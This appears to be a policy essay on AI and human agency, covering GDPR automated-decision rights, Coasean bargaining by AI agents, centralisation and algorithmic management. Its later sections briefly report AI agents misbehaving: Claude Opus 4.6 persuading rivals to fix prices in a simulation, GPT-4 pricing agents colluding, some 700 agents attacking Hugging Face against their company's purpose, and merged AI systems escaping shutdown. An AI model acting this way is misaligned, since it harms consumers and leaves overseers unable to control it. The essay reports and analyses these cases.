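The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court said that the customer must receive an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that the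 information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would regard this as incomplete. In *Beyond Transparency*, she argues that disclosing a system, or explaining how different data would have changed the result, promises to empower individuals but makes them dependent in problematic ways. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise power. A letter saying that the tenant would have received 70 more without her overtime tells her what to dispute, but it doesn't tell her or the public who decided that a single month should count, or how many others lost money because of it.

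In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an organisation can rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the right to human intervention in those cases. The proposal would give companies more certainty but weaken the presumption that a person normally decides.

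Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes as high-risk, among others, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware that they may trust the output too readily. The experiments give reason to doubt that this awareness will be enough, because the doctors in Pakistan had been trained in using AI.

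The duty was scheduled to apply from August 2026. A separate omnibus law on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act would probably not have covered a scheme like Robodebt. It defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce an output, and is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a yearly income by 26, which requires no inference. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

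### The tenant's appeal

Suppose the tenant lives in the EU. The council's model reduced her benefit without a person reviewing her case, so Article 22 applies, and the council needs a national law that permits this and protects her. She can ask for the logic behind the decision, and after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling the council cannot simply send her a formula. It should tell her that it counted the overtime she had worked in one month as if she would work it in all 12.

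She can then contest the decision by sending in her payslips and a note from her employer, and an official who can change the decision restores the 70 a month. A reviewer who had merely approved the model's output beforehand would probably have missed the mistake, because the payroll figures were correct and did not show that the overtime had ended.

The delay still matters, because a four-month appeal would leave her 280 short, which could put her behind with the rent. The council could avoid this by paying the old amount until it has decided the appeal and recovering the difference if she loses. It would sometimes fail to get the money back, but it can bear that loss more easily than a tenant can manage without the money.

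Her success also doesn't help other claimants. If the same rule has wrongly cut 200 people's benefits by 70 a month each, and 20 of them appeal and win, the council still underpays the other 180 by a total of 12,600 a month. Those who did not appeal may be the ones least able to understand the letter. Australia's tribunals left Robodebt's other recipients in this position. To avoid this, the council would have to treat a successful appeal as evidence about the rule, recalculate the benefit of everyone affected, and pay them without waiting for complaints. This is much easier with computers than with paper files, because the council can find all 200 people using the same records it used to cut their benefits.

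## Scenario: AI agents that make bargaining cheap

The council's overtime rule failed the tenant because it treated all overtime alike. Many rules are crude in this way, since working out a separate arrangement for each person would take more effort than it is worth. AI agents could reduce that effort. If everyone had an agent that could bargain easily with the others, people might settle by private agreement much of what public rules now decide.

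### The cost of making a deal

The scenario builds on Ronald Coase's point that using a market takes work. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) says that people have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they get and settle disputes. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs.

In 1960 Coase applied the idea to neighbours who harm each other, using the example of straying cattle. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample 80 euros' worth of a farmer's crops each year, and a fence would cost 50 euros a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he builds the fence, because 50 is less than 80. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer pays him to build it, for the same reason. The fence gets built either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

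*The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) separates two claims in this result. The efficiency claim is that people will reach the most valuable arrangement by bargaining, whoever starts with the right. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same arrangement whoever starts with it.

Both claims assume that bargaining is free. If a lawyer charges 40 to draw up the agreement, the farmer won't pay for the fence, because the fence would leave him only 30 better off. A rancher who was liable for the damage would still build it. So when bargaining costs money, the law can determine whether the fence gets built.

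Coase saw the theorem as a step towards studying real economies, where bargaining is expensive and a government may do better than private negotiation. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* says that if transaction costs were zero, a great deal of legislation would be pointless. That was a thought experiment in 1991, but some people now treat it as a rough forecast.

### A city of small bargains

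Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest account of such a society. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his example, a resident's child has asthma, so her agent asks a high price for letting diesel lorries into her street. A lorry's agent sees the price while planning the route, and either pays or chooses another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their price to zero. A health insurer might offer a customer a lower premium if she lets her agent discourage her from buying sugary food.

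Krier prefers this to regulation because a planner can't know how much each person minds a particular lorry on a particular day. When his old neighbourhood in London closed its roads to cars at certain times, taxi drivers and local shopkeepers suffered along with everybody else who wanted to drive through. Agents could let a taxi pay to cut through, at a price that could change by the minute. Krier describes this as a shift in governance "from statute to thermostat". The state would still define rights, enforce contracts and forbid what nobody should be able to buy, such as the freedom to create a dangerous pathogen.

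Shahidi and colleagues see large possible economic gains from such agents. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and companies profit from the mistake. An agent that worked out the right contract would end that profit and give companies more reason to improve what they sell.

Agents could also run systems that don't need prices. In one system, called deferred acceptance, every job seeker applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no more rejections. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The method requires long rankings, which few people have the patience to write, but an agent could produce them from a short description of what someone wants.

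### Does cheap bargaining enlarge human agency?

The case for the scenario depends on four conditions:

1. AI agents make bargaining cheap for everyone.
2. The agents know what the people they represent want.
3. Somebody enforces the deals.
4. People start with rights and wealth that are fair enough.
5. So more of what happens to people depends on what they want, and human agency grows.

None of the conditions has to hold perfectly. Rothschild objects in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that researchers tend to compare AI agents with an all-knowing ideal rather than with the people the agents would assist or replace. In Krier's street example, the alternative to bargaining by agents is a council that bans all lorries or none.

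#### Who gets cheap bargaining

Krier thinks legal work that now costs $10,000 might come to cost pennies, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to be cheap, because copying software costs almost nothing. But if agents do better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes. In Anthropic's trial, employees lost money when the other side had a stronger model. Krier suggests that governments could give people vouchers for agents, as Sweden does for schools, or an equal allowance of computing power. This would guarantee everyone an agent, but it wouldn't guarantee that a tenant's agent is as good as the landlord's.

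Making bargaining easier can also overload a market, because some transaction costs are useful. Suppose 100 job seekers used to send five applications each, and their agents now send 200 each. Employers get 20,000 applications instead of 500 for the same number of jobs, and a careful cover letter no longer shows that the writer wants this job in particular. Each applicant has acted sensibly, but together they have made it harder for employers to choose well. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by restoring some costs, for example by charging for each post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI systems that read their pages.

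Sellers can adapt too. Prices for the same product largely failed to converge after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected them to. Shahidi and colleagues think companies facing capable agents may hide their prices in more sophisticated ways. For instance, a hotel could split its rate into a dozen surcharges that depend on one another, so that an agent has to ask about every combination. Rothschild adds that large platforms would keep much of the gain if they shut out other companies' agents.

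Finally, AI agents make it easy to pretend to be many people. If every household in a street gets a fee from each lorry, a fraudster could profit by registering 50 imaginary households. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove each account belongs to a different human, including one that scans people's irises. A resident who refused the scan might then get no fee.

#### What the agents know and reveal

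A single agent can misread the person it represents, and in this scenario it would have to put a price on thousands of small things she has never thought about. Krier accepts that the agent's understanding of her would never be perfect, but he expects it to improve through long conversations and to change as she does.

Perfect knowledge of a user's preferences would create a different problem. If a tenant's agent reveals that she would pay a lot for quiet, a landlord can charge her more for it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that prices tailored to each customer can make more deals possible while leaving customers with less of the benefit. Both her agent and the landlord's therefore have a reason to hide what they know.

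Hidden information can stop a deal that would suit both sides. A buyer who would pay 100 and a seller who would accept 90 may never agree, because each holds out for a better price. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when either side might value the item more and each keeps its valuation private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens unless an outsider puts in money. The theorem still applies when faster AI agents can make more offers.

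#### Who enforces the deals

For small bargains, Krier relies on reputation and on escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have kept their promises. For larger ones, he relies on courts. This is sensible, but it means cheap bargaining depends on a good deal of law. Coase observed that stock exchanges, which economists often use as examples of nearly perfect markets, regulate their traders in great detail. Without those rules, traders couldn't conclude deals so quickly.

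A deal with the state is much harder to enforce. Krier takes this objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calls it the problem of a "political Coase theorem". Rulers and citizens could often both gain if the rulers gave up some power in exchange for money or safety. But those who keep political power can't credibly promise not to use it later, because nobody can force them to keep the promise. For example, a government might accept payment from a town for never building an airport there, and the next government might build it anyway.

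Krier replies that open bargaining would make breaking such a promise more politically damaging, because everyone could see what the promise was worth. He would also automate the auditing of public spending and the search for corruption. Both would help more in a country where voters and judges can punish a government than in one where they can't, and where they can't, a ruler who controls the auditing software can change what it looks for. Even in a democracy, exposure can work slowly, as it did with Robodebt.

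### A lorry and 20 households

The condition about fair starting points is easiest to judge with numbers, and the ones here are invented. A lorry can drive down a street of 20 households or take a detour that costs its owner 5 euros. The households have a right to clean air, and each asks for 0.30 euros to let the lorry pass. Together they ask for 6 euros, so the owner sends the lorry on the detour.

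In a poorer street, people need the money more, so each household asks for 0.15 euros. The total is 3 euros, and the owner saves 2 euros by driving through. The fumes do the same harm to just as many people. A haulage company whose maps include both streets will send all its lorries through the poorer one.

The best reply to the objection is that the poorer households are paid and, by their own judgment, are better off than if nobody had made an offer. This reply depends on their keeping the money, and households that rent may not. Medema and Zerbe report the argument that regular payments of this kind become part of the land's value. With ten lorries a day at 0.15 euros each, a flat brings in about 45 euros a month. A landlord can raise the rent by much of that, leaving the tenants with little compensation for breathing the fumes.

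If the lorry has the right to pass instead, the households have to pay for the detour. If each would pay 0.30 euros, they can raise 6 euros for a detour that costs 5. However, people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because they can only pay what they have. Medema and Zerbe cite surveys on environmental goods in which people demanded between two and nineteen times what they would pay. If these households would pay only half of what they would have demanded, they raise 3 euros and the lorry drives through. The air in the street then depends on who held the right at the start, contrary to the invariance claim.

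### Free riders

The detour may not happen even if every household is willing to pay up to 0.30. Seventeen households can cover the cost of 5, since 17 times 0.30 is 5.10, but 16 cannot. If all 20 join, each pays 0.25 and gains 0.05. But any one household could do better by staying out and getting the clean air for free, because the other 19 would still pay.

The group shrinks in this way until 17 are left. Each of them now pays just over 29 cents for something worth 30, and gains about half a cent. If joining costs even one cent, it isn't worth it, and the arrangement collapses.

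*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) found the same weakness in a model where people first decide whether to take part and then bargain with the others who joined. An efficient result was possible, but even very small transaction costs prevented it. This is a problem for the scenario because AI agents can bring transaction costs close to zero but can't eliminate them.

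Real people seem to do somewhat better. When Hong and Lim (2016) had participants play the game that Dixit and Olson describe, the groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, especially with more players.

Agents could also make conditional promises, such as to pay 0.25 only if all 20 households do. A household that stayed out would then not get clean air. But this works only if the other 19 would really let the deal fail when one household refuses, even though all 19 would gain by going ahead without it. Such promises also let one household that doesn't mind fumes block the deal for everyone else. The council could instead solve the problem by taxing every household 0.25.

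### Holdouts

The opposite problem arises when somebody has to buy the agreement of many people. A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner near a site can expect some of them to demand an absurd price. Krier proposes bargaining clubs, in which each owner privately tells the software the least she would accept, and the software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because all members get the same payment.

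That is true of most members, but not of the one with the highest figure. Suppose 19 owners would accept 1,000 each and one would accept 3,000. To satisfy everyone with equal payments, the club has to ask for 3,000 each, or 60,000 in total. If the last owner claims 4,000 instead, the price rises to 80,000, and she gets 1,000 more if the developer can afford it. The club could prevent this by letting a majority accept an offer for everyone, but it would then be overruling some of its members, as a council does.

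Krier's next remedy is a tax on the value people claim. An owner who says her home is worth $10 million to block a building has to pay tax on $10 million, which at 1% would be $100,000 a year. The tax discourages bluffing, but it also charges people for being attached to their homes. A pensioner who truly wouldn't move for less than a fortune would have to claim a lower figure or pay tax she can't afford.

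He also wants any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as those who would have lived in the new flats. Politicians seldom hear from these people today because they are scattered and mostly don't know what they have lost. Giving them a voice is one of the most attractive parts of the scenario. But somebody has to estimate their loss, and homeowners and would-be residents will disagree about the estimate as bitterly as they now do about the building.

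### Prices or votes

Krier doesn't want money to settle everything, so his agents would work in two modes. One would decide matters such as delivery routes by what people are willing to pay, and the other would give each person's view equal weight on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood.

It is hard to decide which questions belong to which mode. The lorry is a commercial vehicle on a delivery route, but its effect on a child with asthma is hardly a commercial matter. Krier's own examples show how easily a question can move from one mode to another. He reserves neighbourhood character for equal votes, but a few paragraphs later he lets a developer settle a dispute over an ugly building by paying homeowners enough. The person who assigns questions to a mode therefore has much of the power of someone who writes the options on a ballot.

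The starting rights matter just as much. Krier calls them a constitutional choice. He says they should be chosen democratically, starting from the rights that courts have developed over centuries. In most places those rights favour owners. The developer in his example pays homeowners, so the tenant would have nothing to sell. Her agent could offer money for family-sized flats, but a company with several thousand homes could offer more.

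Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, concedes that people who start with more tend to gain more from bargaining, but thinks this may be acceptable if everybody's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice has two units of wealth, Bob has one and both double every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This is a reasonable answer for things people can make more of, such as medicines, but not for a flat on the only quiet street in town, because Alice can outbid Bob for it every year.

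### When the sellers' agents cooperate

Companies' agents can learn from one another as well as compete. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to start a temporary price war to punish a rival that undercut them. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI agents may cause similar complications when they set prices.

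Language models can collude on prices without long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly came to set high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high those prices were. In early 2026, the company Andon Labs had models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to make as much money as they could. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

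These were simulations with a few sellers, where cooperation is easiest. There is some evidence from real markets too. A study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, without admitting wrongdoing.

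Prosecutors could object to RealPage's software because it pooled data. Cartel law mostly forbids agreements, and pricing programs that each learn separately not to undercut the others may never make one. A tenant's agent could then compare every flat in town and still find no landlord willing to lower the rent.

One problem with a ban on all joint pricing is that it would also stop residents from bargaining as a group. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly agreeing on a single price for accepting a factory's pollution, which he compares to a union. Such a group is technically also a cartel, so to exempt it, lawmakers would have to explain why residents may set prices jointly when landlords may not. The usual explanation is that each resident is weak alone, but this doesn't clearly apply to a group of rich homeowners.

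### When a price changes the thing it measures

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss village whether they would accept a store for nuclear waste nearby. About half said yes. When the researchers asked again and offered a yearly payment, only about a quarter agreed, and raising the sum changed few minds. Many had apparently seen accepting the store as a civic duty, and the payment made it more like taking a bribe. A Coasean bargain, which relies on such payments, would have failed in that village, though a simple request might have worked.

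The change can be hard to undo. In another study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some day-care centres in Haifa introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had once felt guilty now seemed to think of late pickup as a service.

Another example comes from Robert Ellickson's research in Shasta County, California, which Medema and Zerbe describe. The law on straying cattle differed between the two halves of the county, but cattle owners in both took responsibility for damage. They followed a local norm, and the legal right that Coase's farmers and ranchers would have traded made little difference.

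Krier's agents would drop their price for a woman in labour, as decent neighbours would. But the neighbours themselves would not have done it, and might not hear about it until later, if at all. She would owe her quick journey to a setting in their software. This matters little for a single trip to hospital, but it matters more if people get used to seeing neighbours as parties to transactions, because norms like those in Shasta County depend on people noticing what others do for them.

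This suggests that a town should find out how residents see a problem before putting a price on it, and that an experiment with prices may not be fully reversible. The concern doesn't apply to everything that could be priced, since few people feel that a taxi's short cut has a meaning that money would spoil.

### Tools for agreement and for conspiracy

AI could also make it easier for people to coordinate without buying and selling. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six AI tools that could help groups reach agreements and keep them. The simplest is a facilitator that would do for groups of up to 300 people roughly what the Habermas Machine does for five, and suggest next steps. Another tool, a matchmaker, would introduce people who have something to gain from one another, such as 40 tenants in different buildings who have the same landlord and whose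 boilers are all broken.

Other tools are for parties that distrust each other. In a negotiation, a neutral system would receive both sides' secrets and suggest terms without revealing those secrets to the other side. An AI arbitrator would settle disputes cheaply, with appeals to a human for a higher fee. An AI auditor could read a company's confidential files, answer agreed questions about them and delete its copy. A similar system could compare a public body's internal records with what the body tells the public. Forethought mentions the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of a faulty computer system. Earlier access to the records might have exposed the fault.

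Forethought, a research organisation, considers the facilitator feasible with current technology. When the stakes are high, the negotiator and the confidential auditor need more security than anyone can yet provide.

The same tools would help people who want to fix prices, run a crime ring or plan a coup. Conspirators usually face high transaction costs too, because they have to find partners without alerting the police, divide the proceeds without a court, and trust people who have shown that they break rules. A private matchmaker and a confidential auditor would make all of this easier.

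One argument for building the tools anyway is that small groups with a clear interest already organise fairly easily, whereas large groups rarely manage it. If so, easier coordination should help the 40 tenants more than the three landlords, who can already talk to each other easily. This is plausible for tools that work in the open, but much less so for confidential ones, because secrecy helps a cartel far more than a tenants' association. Forethought leans towards building the tools, provided that developers choose the designs carefully, but is unsure which of them would do more good than harm. The matchmaker is a hard case because governments and companies can use it for surveillance if many people can see its data, and criminals can use it to find each other if nobody can.

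### The street under the four tests

The scenario does best on influence. A resident could affect which lorries pass her door, something that might take her years of campaigning today. But her influence would depend on her income and the rights she started with, and her child would have none except through her. Equal votes would correct this on the questions that were put to a vote.

People would probably find decisions harder to understand. Anyone can read a sign that bans lorries, but under Krier's system a lorry passes because 20 agents' figures added up to less than 5 euros that afternoon. A resident's agent could tell her its own figure, but the others would be private. However, she may never have learned why the planning committee made its decisions either, and a public log of totals and payments would tell her more than many committees do.

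It is doubtful that the 0.30 counts as her own decision, since her agent inferred it and she may never have looked at it. The insurer's offer is less worrying than it seems, because if she accepts a discount for avoiding sugar, she has chosen a plan for herself and can drop it. People most need to make the collective decisions themselves, about who starts with which right and which questions go to a vote. Residents would have to make these decisions together, and they may be out of practice if their agents have been settling every other dispute for years.

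Single bargains would be easy to reverse, because a resident who regrets letting lorries through could raise her price the next morning. The system would be much harder to reverse. If the town had given lorries a right to pass and hauliers had since paid for depots that depend on it, a council that wanted to bring back the old ban would have to compensate the hauliers or break its promise. It might also no longer employ anyone who knows how to write traffic rules. A resident who switched off her agent would lose the payments, and the lorries would still come through.

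## Scenario: AI that moves decisions to the centre

When residents' agents charge lorries for using a street, each household's agent reveals only a price, not the reasons behind it, such as a child's asthma. AI systems could instead gather this information and send it to a council, ministry or head office, which would decide for everyone. For decades, economists had a strong reason to think such centres would decide badly.

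### Hayek and the person on the spot

In a dispute about socialism, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owned every factory, there would be no real prices for machines and materials, so planners could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. Hayek (1945) objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the planners would still lack the facts they needed for their calculations.

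Many of these facts are known only to particular people. A shipper may make his living by knowing which steamers will sail half empty next week. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises why such knowledge is hard to collect. It is scattered in fragments that may contradict one another, people often can't put it into words, and it changes so fast that a report may be out of date when it arrives. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices what was scarce elsewhere.

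Faster computers alone do not answer this objection. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) simulates economies with one planning centre or several, but acknowledges that its planners do not yet face a common discovery problem. They allocate resources using fixed production recipes, whereas Hayek's planners would first have to discover the recipes.

Hayek was writing about whole economies, but his argument has also protected the freedom of people inside organisations to make some decisions. An employer who can't know what a café manager knows has to let her decide some things, whether or not he respects her judgement. If AI gives him as much knowledge as she has, he no longer has to let her decide anything, and anyone who thinks she should still decide some things will have to give a different reason.

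### Two cafés and a headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents a model of when central control is worthwhile. In the model, two managers each run a café, and a headquarters can work with both. Under central ownership, the headquarters owns the ovens and premises of both cafés, while under decentralised ownership, each manager owns her own. The owner decides how to use these assets in situations the contract doesn't cover.

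The three parties first agree on who will own what. Each then decides how much effort to put in, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so it depends on what each party expects to gain. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join the business.

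There are six such orders. In three of them, a manager arrives before the headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone, because the managers can't form a business without the headquarters. In one, she joins the headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining two, she arrives last and completes the business. She therefore receives half of what her extra effort would produce if she worked alone, a sixth of what it would produce with only the headquarters, and a third of what it would produce in the complete business.

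The model has two key numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together instead of only hers. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could achieve without headquarters.

Suppose an extra day of her effort is worth 60 when she works with the headquarters and only her own café's assets. If α is 0.2, the same day is worth 12 when she works alone. Her share from the complete business is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. If she owns her café, she gets a sixth of 60 and half of 12, which makes 16. If the headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone because she has no oven, but the 60 becomes 60λ, and a sixth of that is 10λ. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort if 10λ is greater than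 16, which means that λ must exceed 1.6. In general the condition is

λ > 1 + 3α.

At a λ of 1.8, she would get 18 under central ownership and 16 if she owned the café. The headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the assets, so central ownership can be better even when λ is below the threshold.

### When the knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. They assume that a café is worthless to anyone without knowledge of its customers, and that only its manager has this knowledge. If the headquarters owns both cafés but works with only one manager, the other café's ovens add nothing because nobody present knows how to use them. The manager then gets 10 for her extra day instead of 18, but she would still get 16 if she owned her café. The headquarters has the same incentives either way, so the managers should own their cafés, however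 large λ is.

AI can reverse this result by putting the manager's knowledge into a form that others can use. If software learns from sales records and weather forecasts how many cinnamon buns to bake on a wet Tuesday, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens. The original condition then applies again, and central ownership is better if λ exceeds 1.6.

Even a headquarters that has all the knowledge may be unable to process it. If there are N cafés and the headquarters can handle K of them, the condition becomes

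λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if the headquarters can handle five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI that can take in more information makes the condition easier to meet.

"Better" in this model means more valuable output. The manager's say in how her café runs isn't counted, so the model can't show whether she should give it up for a larger output. The model also leaves out how people react to being copied. A manager who expects software to absorb whatever she learns may stop learning or keep her best ideas to herself, which would leave the software with less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect centralisation to weaken people's incentives to invest in their skills.

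### From cookies to call centres

Head offices were taking decisions away from shops long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that told its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

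Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' combined market share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits their prediction of larger firms, but other things also helped big retailers grow, including cheap imports and out-of-town sites. A large chain can also leave many decisions to its store managers, so market share is weak evidence about who makes them.

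Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of some 5,000 customer support workers comes closer to the mechanism in the model. Many of the workers received an AI assistant trained on past conversations, and those with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained much more, while the most skilled gained little, which suggests that the assistant had passed on some of the best workers' methods. But that knowledge went to other workers, who still talked to the customers themselves. Once software can copy know-how, a company can distribute it as well as collect it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can sometimes favour decentralisation.

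### Reasons to keep decisions local

Some knowledge remains hard to copy. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, people are still better than AI at reading a face, folding laundry and recognising cases that are rare in the data. Tastes can also be unusual or hard to infer. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do. A viewer may remember what a friend said about a film, but the platform has this information only if she reports it. A café chain could ask its customers what they want, but it would need to know which questions to ask.

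Distance and delay would matter even if machines made all the decisions. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth before avoiding a rock. Nobody can write rules for every event, so a local system may also need the authority to deal with surprises. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that local control may have advantages when circumstances change quickly.

Law and preference can also keep people in charge where a central system would be more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy laws can stop companies from pooling data, and many people want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to affect less of the economy as AI improves. If so, law and preference would have to provide more of the protection that Hayek's argument gave to local decisions.

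### When AI systems coordinate with one another

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares how companies and AI systems could cooperate. Two companies can trade or merge. Merging avoids some of the transaction costs of trading, but a bigger company has more trouble keeping its employees working towards its aims. Two AI systems could merge by creating a third that pursues a combination of their goals, and it would have no employees to supervise.

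*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Companies often produce more cheaply as they grow, until office politics, shirking and supervision cost more than the extra size saves. If copies of one AGI did all the work and served the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear. Judging only by output, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not control the entire economy. Dai also suggests that some governments might nationalise everything and put one AGI in control to outcompete countries that refused to do so.

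The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised several objections in the discussion of Dai's post. Large organisations have trouble partly because their plans are too complicated to communicate, even to loyal staff. AI services built for different tasks might not share the same goals. Competition law already prevents many mergers, and voters can resist the concentration of power. Countries can survive with less efficient economies, so the pressure to imitate a centralised one may be weak. Shah thought the argument should mainly increase concern about governments that people can no longer control.

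Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost like separate firms and step in only where coordination is worthwhile. He also thought that countries that resisted centralisation might fall behind and lose influence. This second reply depends on central control being more productive. As a reason for caution, Dai noted that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets.

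Evidence from 2026 gives only limited support to the idea that AI agents can coordinate easily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which groups of agents often did no better than a single strong one, and in Liu's experiments groups lost information at each handoff. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a large scale, but for a purpose their company had not given them. The enormous firm Dai describes needs agents that cooperate with one another and still do what the person at the top wants.

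Easy merging would also make AI systems harder to control. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, an earlier post by Dai, notes that a system people can shut down or change could hardly merge with one they can't, because the merged system could not be both under their control and outside it. If merged systems were more productive, companies would be under pressure to give up the power to switch their systems off.

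### Workers with an algorithm for a manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work, and sometimes to set their pay or dismiss them. It is already common in Europe, at least in simple forms. An OECD survey published in 2025 found that 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, on average, used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, though the definition is broad enough to include fairly ordinary software. In a survey of some 70,000 EU workers by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also published in 2025, about 37% said that digital tools monitored their working hours. Monitoring alone does not take decisions away from workers, so this figure is weak evidence of how many people are managed by an algorithm.

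Most managers in the OECD survey thought the tools improved their decisions. But 28% worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they couldn't easily follow the tools' reasoning. A manager who doesn't understand why the software gave a worker fewer shifts is unlikely to be able to explain it to the worker.

Warehouse software can divide a job into very small steps. In December 2023, the French data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company, partly over measurements from workers' scanners. One indicator flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another flagged ten minutes or more without a scan. Amazon disputed the decision. The scanner records that a worker stopped, but not that she was helping a new colleague.

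Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe delivery and ride-hailing platforms that use algorithms to hire and fire workers, assign tasks and set pay. The practice has spread from food delivery to cleaning, care work and translation.

In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory. Riders who cancelled a booked shift late, or failed to turn up, lost priority in choosing later shifts, whether they had overslept, were ill or were on strike. A human dispatcher might have asked for the reason, but Deliveroo's system ranked riders without that information. The case is evidence that companies sometimes centralise decisions before they have the knowledge to make them well.

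The effect on pay is harder to isolate. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber introduced a pricing system that varied fares and drivers' pay separately, its typical share of a fare rose from about 25% to 29%. Drivers could no longer work out their pay from time and distance, so the change was hard for any one driver to notice.

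Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than 4 euros an hour after expenses. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protection for workers. Low pay also has causes besides software, including the workers' self-employed status and the number of people competing for orders. But a rider who can't see how the app distributes orders has little chance of telling these causes apart.

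### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to give platform workers more protection. The Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of them as self-employed. Under the directive, the law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform must then prove otherwise, and that automated monitoring and decision-making are among the facts that can show control.

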